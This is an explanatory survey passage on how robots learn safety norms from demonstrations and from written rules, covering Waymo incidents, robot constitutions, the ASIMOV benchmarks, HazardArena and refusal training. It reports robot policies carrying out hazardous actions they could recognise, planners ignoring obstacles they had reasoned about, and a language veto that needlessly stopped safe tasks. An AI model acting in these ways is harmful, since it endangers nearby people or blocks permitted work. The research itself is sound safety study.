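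The cars have had particular trouble when people override the usual traffic rules. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because they had problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where someone was directing traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had already banned the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

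Most people know to follow a police officer's signals even when they contradict the traffic light. Such scenes are rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings used to train a policy would include few of them. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a broader pattern of cars encountering unexpected situations as the service expands to 15 US cities and beyond. This fits the theoretical warning about unrecorded situations, but the failures could also come from hand-written rules or from errors in recognizing gestures on camera.

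### Robots in homes and workplaces

There is much less public evidence about robots that learned from demonstrations. Car companies have to report many crashes that involve driving automation, which is how NHTSA obtained some of its cases against Tesla. US employers have to report serious workplace injuries, but they don't have to explain how a robot was trained. If a household robot breaks a glass or bruises someone's arm, there may be no report. No public count of injuries or damage seems to separate robots trained on demonstrations from those programmed by hand.

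Developers mostly publish results about useful work, such as the espresso robot's long run, rather than how close the arms came to people or how often somebody had to step out of the way. A good safety record would also be hard to interpret without knowing how much time the robot spent near people, because a robot behind a fence can go years without hurting anyone even if its movements would be dangerous at close range.

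When a robot works outside a fence, engineers can limit its speed and force. Suppose a robot arm is limited to 25 centimeters a second. A policy that learned caution from its operators approaches a seated person at 20 centimeters a second. A careless policy commands 80, but the limit holds the arm to 25. A visitor would see two slow robots and might reasonably conclude that both had learned to be careful.

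The speed limit can also affect the demonstrations. If it was on while operators controlled the arm, even an operator in a hurry would have produced slow recordings. A policy trained on them might stay slow after engineers raised the limit. Its slowness would then look like a habit learned from people, although it came from the original limit.

Remote supervision also makes it hard to tell whether a robot's behavior came from its policy. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote workers guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. If the robot waits for a child to pass, the policy may have recognized the child, or a worker may have stopped the robot. If a worker did, that decision can become a new demonstration, and a later version of the policy might wait without help.

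Companies could separate these influences with records that their robots can easily keep: the action the policy proposed at each moment, the action the robot carried out, and whether a safety limit or a person had changed the proposed action. Researchers could then compare the speeds proposed near people with those proposed in an empty room. In the earlier example, the careful policy would propose 20 centimeters a second near the seated person and the careless one 80, even though the two arms moved at almost the same speed. Researchers would still need the training recordings to check whether the careful policy had learned this from its operators.

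## Rules stated in text compared with habits shown in demonstrations

Recordings of operators show what people did, but someone still has to judge whether they should have done it. Text can state that judgment directly. A VLA also starts from a model trained on internet text and images, so it may have been exposed to many norms before it is trained on any demonstrations.

### Five differences

The difference between stated rules and demonstrated habits is clearest for prohibitions. The rule "Never hand anyone a knife blade first" takes one sentence to state. If the operators were careful, recordings of knife handovers contain only handle-first examples, and nothing in them indicates that blade-first handovers are wrong. Algorithms can infer some prohibitions from the shortcuts people don't take, but only if the people's goal is known.

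Text can also supply reasons. Suppose operators always turn pan handles toward the back of the stove. A robot that copies them will do the same with pans. If it also learns from a written note that children pull on handles, it could move a kettle cord that hangs off the counter, even if no operator ever did.

Demonstrations and written rules each have a weakness in handling exceptions. A hospital robot that learned from recordings to keep a fire door closed would need to see a stretcher come through before it learned to hold the door open. A written rule can cover stretchers in a clause, but its writer has to think of them in advance, whereas a porter would simply open the door when one arrived.

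Web text covers far more hazards than any robot dataset, which matters most in situations the robot has never encountered. A cleaning robot's training data may include no recording of a button battery lying near a toddler, but the web has plenty of warnings that a swallowed battery can badly burn a child's throat.

People also use text to criticize common behavior. For example, many people leave sharp knives in soapy dishwater, and a dishwashing robot that copied them would do the same, although kitchen-safety advice warns against it. Similarly, recordings of drivers show rolling stops, which traffic law forbids.

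### What text leaves out

Written rules are usually vague about how to perform an action. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated rule for robots that reads "I should move slowly and predictably when working near humans". The rule doesn't specify how slowly, or what counts as near. A recording of someone carrying a full glass past a guest captures the person's speed at every moment, the distance to the guest in centimeters, where the person began to slow down and, with the right sensors, the grip on the glass.

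Engineers can write down a few of these numbers, such as a speed limit, but hardly anyone has written down how long to keep hold of a cup after the other person has touched it. *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (Xiang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a robot can carry out the same task from the same starting point in infinitely many ways, whereas there are comparatively few ways to word a given meaning. Demonstrations narrow down the possible movements much better than a sentence can.

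Text, too, mixes norms with other material. Li and colleagues point out that web data also exposes a model to bias, misinformation and harmful content. A model trained to predict text learns to predict crime novels and bad advice as well as safety manuals, so somebody has to pick out the norms, either by further training or by writing a list.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed *robot constitutions*, which are lists of rules in plain language that engineers put before a model's other instructions. To test these constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

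Many of its questions began as video frames of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made it. The model then wrote instructions for the new scene, some harmless and some harmful, and rules that would prevent the harm. One instruction tells a recycling robot to ignore a watching child and crush the trash with its gripper. Other questions came from hospital injury reports and from moral dilemmas.

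The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions or actions, and people labeled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. Given a scene and a constitution, a model had to decide whether the instruction broke the rules. With the best generated constitution, its answers matched people's labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people.

Exceptions were a large part of the difficulty with written rules. Under Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, a robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Sermanet and colleagues had a model repeatedly generate situations in which a rule failed and then amend the rule. For one constitution, this raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

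Even the best result leaves about one answer in six wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed dangers from needless refusals. More importantly, ASIMOV scores a model's answers about instructions without testing how it controls a robot. The team also showed a robot rejecting instructions that broke its constitution.

Later versions came closer to testing action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and tested whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body. According to *ARC* (2026), every major model of the time broke these limits in at least 30% of cases. Models did better after further training to reason about written limits.

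The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot by calling other programs, including a VLA. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the test covers whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. These decisions have physical consequences, though the VLA still determines how the arm moves.

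### Do written norms reach the motors?

A model may recognize a danger in words and still control a robot as if the danger weren't there. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of scenes that call for nearly the same movement, one safe and one dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four VLAs only on safe demonstrations. As the VLAs got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous ones more often.

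On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a mannequin in place of the baby, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Some failures on dangerous tasks were just clumsiness. In simulation, $\pi_0$ reached the point just before the harmful act in 61% of runs but completed the act in 33%.

Chen and colleagues showed the same kinds of hazard to Qwen3-VL-32B, an image-and-text model. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the hazards to people. This is strong evidence of a gap between what such models can recognize and what VLAs do, but it doesn't prove that $\pi_0$ lost knowledge, because $\pi_0$ started from a different model, PaliGemma.

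*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) compared VLAs with the image-and-text models they were built from, testing general knowledge instead of hazards. The VLAs answered each question by having a simulated robot place a cube on one of two pictures, so guessing would be right about half the time. The image-and-text models answered in words. Two of the 12 subjects, traffic signs and public signs, concern norms.

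| Model | Colors | Traffic signs | Public signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, answering in words | 96% | 76% | 75% |
| OpenVLA, built on Prismatic | 89% | 46% | 49% |
| PaliGemma, answering in words | 47% | 49% | 48% |
| $\pi_0$, built on PaliGemma | 86% | 48% | 46% |
| Magma, a VLA | 89% | 80% | 88% |

OpenVLA could still act on colors, so poor control of the arm doesn't fully explain its trouble with signs. The comparison for $\pi_0$ is less useful because the written test probably understated PaliGemma's knowledge. PaliGemma did no better than chance even on colors, which $\pi_0$ handled well. On most subjects, the original models scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher than the VLAs.

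Some of the missing knowledge was still inside the VLAs. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from a network's internal activity, on subjects such as emotions and counting. For $\pi_0$, the best classifier was right 65% of the time using activity from the image-and-text part but only 55% using activity from the part that produces movements, so less of the knowledge seems to reach the second part.

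In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that $\pi_{0.5}$ completed kitchen tasks about equally often whether the stated purpose was harmless or harmful. They also found that signs of harmful intent were clear inside the original language and image-and-text models but weaker after robot training.

One reason may be that robots often don't need the instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions, and it still succeeded in 44.6% of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received them. If a policy can guess the task from the picture, training does little to make it use the instruction, so adding "careful, it's hot" may change nothing.

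### Keeping what the model knew

Part of the damage comes from how engineers attach the movement network. It usually starts with random parameters, and the corrections it sends back during training also change the image-and-text model. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) block those corrections but still let the movement network use the larger model's internal activity. The image-and-text model instead learns about movement by predicting actions in a simplified code, while it continues to train on captions and questions about images.

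This *knowledge insulation* made robots better at following instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, $\pi_0$ picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated model put the spoon in the bin. Continued training on images and text was especially important for objects missing from the robot data. Completely freezing the image-and-text model worked badly because its earlier training didn't cover what robot control requires. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following is still far from perfect, probably because patterns in the demonstrations let the robot ignore the instructions.

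Other teams preserve knowledge differently. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes only the earlier layers and mixes in image captions. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) repairs a finished VLA by merging its parameters with those of another model. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes robot movements in ordinary words, so the model needs only light training and keeps most of its abilities. In that study, a version that used special action codes could still answer questions about images but did worse on unfamiliar robot tasks, which suggests that a robot can keep its knowledge without using it when it acts.

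*ChatVLA-2* (2025) calls some loss during robot training inevitable. Magma was trained on image-and-text data alongside robot data, and its results suggest that a VLA can keep a good deal. But two other VLAs with mixed training, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1, scored only 53% to 64% on the two kinds of signs, so mixing the data isn't enough. These methods also aim mainly at general knowledge and instruction following, so a robot trained with them may reliably pick up the right spoon but still carry it past someone's eye.

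### Language layers, labels and corrections

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a language model that can override it. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B to check the instruction and the camera image at the start of a task and about every 20 steps after that. The model could make the robot hold still.

The veto repeated the judge's errors. It caught none of the property hazards, such as a robot throwing away a ring, and wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Without the camera image, the judge caught more hazards overall (92% instead of 83%), but its false alarm rate rose from 14% to 25%. Such a judge is also too slow to replace a collision filter.

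In other systems, the language model plans the task and passes each step to a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's planning model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed once the area was clear. The robot didn't have to learn to wait from a demonstration. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

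Planners can also fail to act on what they have written. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then made plans that ignored them. In an older test covered by the same survey, the most cautious of nine household agents rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks described in detailed instructions. Newer models are far more capable, but *SafeRelBench* (2026) still found a substantial gap between finishing household tasks and meeting safety conditions along the way. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a safety layer for such planners, excluded GPT-6 Luna from its real-robot tests because the model had moved the arm unpredictably.

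Demonstrations can include written labels. Driess and colleagues labeled some of their recordings with what the robot should do next, and the model learned to predict these labels along with the actions. Such labels mostly name the next step, but they could also describe how to do it. For example, "slow down, a hand is close" would link the slower movement to its cause. A few words can change how a robot acts, as RECAP's "Advantage: positive" label does, although that label mostly favored speed.

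Written corrections work best when they change the task. In a study by Sermanet and colleagues, a model checked instructions against rules and had to write a better instruction when one broke them. When the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, the model's replacement was to turn the stove off first. A robot that can turn off a stove can carry out that correction. A correction such as "Carry it more gently" is harder to follow because the policy needs to have learned which movements count as gentle, and few recordings have such labels.

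### Are explicit rules necessary?

Sermanet and colleagues argue that written rules are worth having even if a model already has common sense. Models differ in what they have learned, and a small, fast model on a robot may lack safety knowledge. People can also read a rule, argue about it and change it. A factory may want robots to freeze whenever someone is near, while a hospital needs them to keep working around people. With written rules, each can edit a sentence instead of recording new demonstrations.

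The case for relying on demonstrations is stronger than the failures of safe-only training suggest. Chen and colleagues mixed equal numbers of safe demonstrations and *refusals*, in which the robot approaches the scene and then returns to its resting position. The table shows how often the real arm completed each task.

| Hazard in the unsafe version | Safe, usual training | Unsafe, usual training | Safe, with refusals | Unsafe, with refusals |
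|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing a baby something dangerous | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Putting an object in a power outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The policy needed no written rules while running, and on average it did the safe tasks as well as before. It also stopped throwing away valuables, a type of hazard the language judge had missed completely. As with the refusals in RoboShackles, a policy can evidently learn to hold back if its training includes examples of doing so.

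But those examples depended on written norms. Chen and colleagues drew their hazard categories partly from a robot safety standard and used a program to generate refusals for instructions they had already classed as unsafe. Ordinary recordings of people at work wouldn't have supplied those refusals. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked alike, which suggests the policy had partly learned to refuse certain objects and phrases instead of recognizing danger.

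The dispute is therefore mainly about hazards missing from the training set. If a policy that had learned to refuse fire and electrical hazards also refused to mix cleaning products, demonstrations might be enough for many decisions about whether to act. Otherwise, someone would have to keep adding examples, and a written rule would cover new cases with less work, provided the robot obeyed it.

Rules alone seem insufficient for deciding how to act. Even a sensible rule such as "Keep farther from people when carrying something hot" doesn't specify a distance, so someone would still have to choose one or measure how far away careful people stay.
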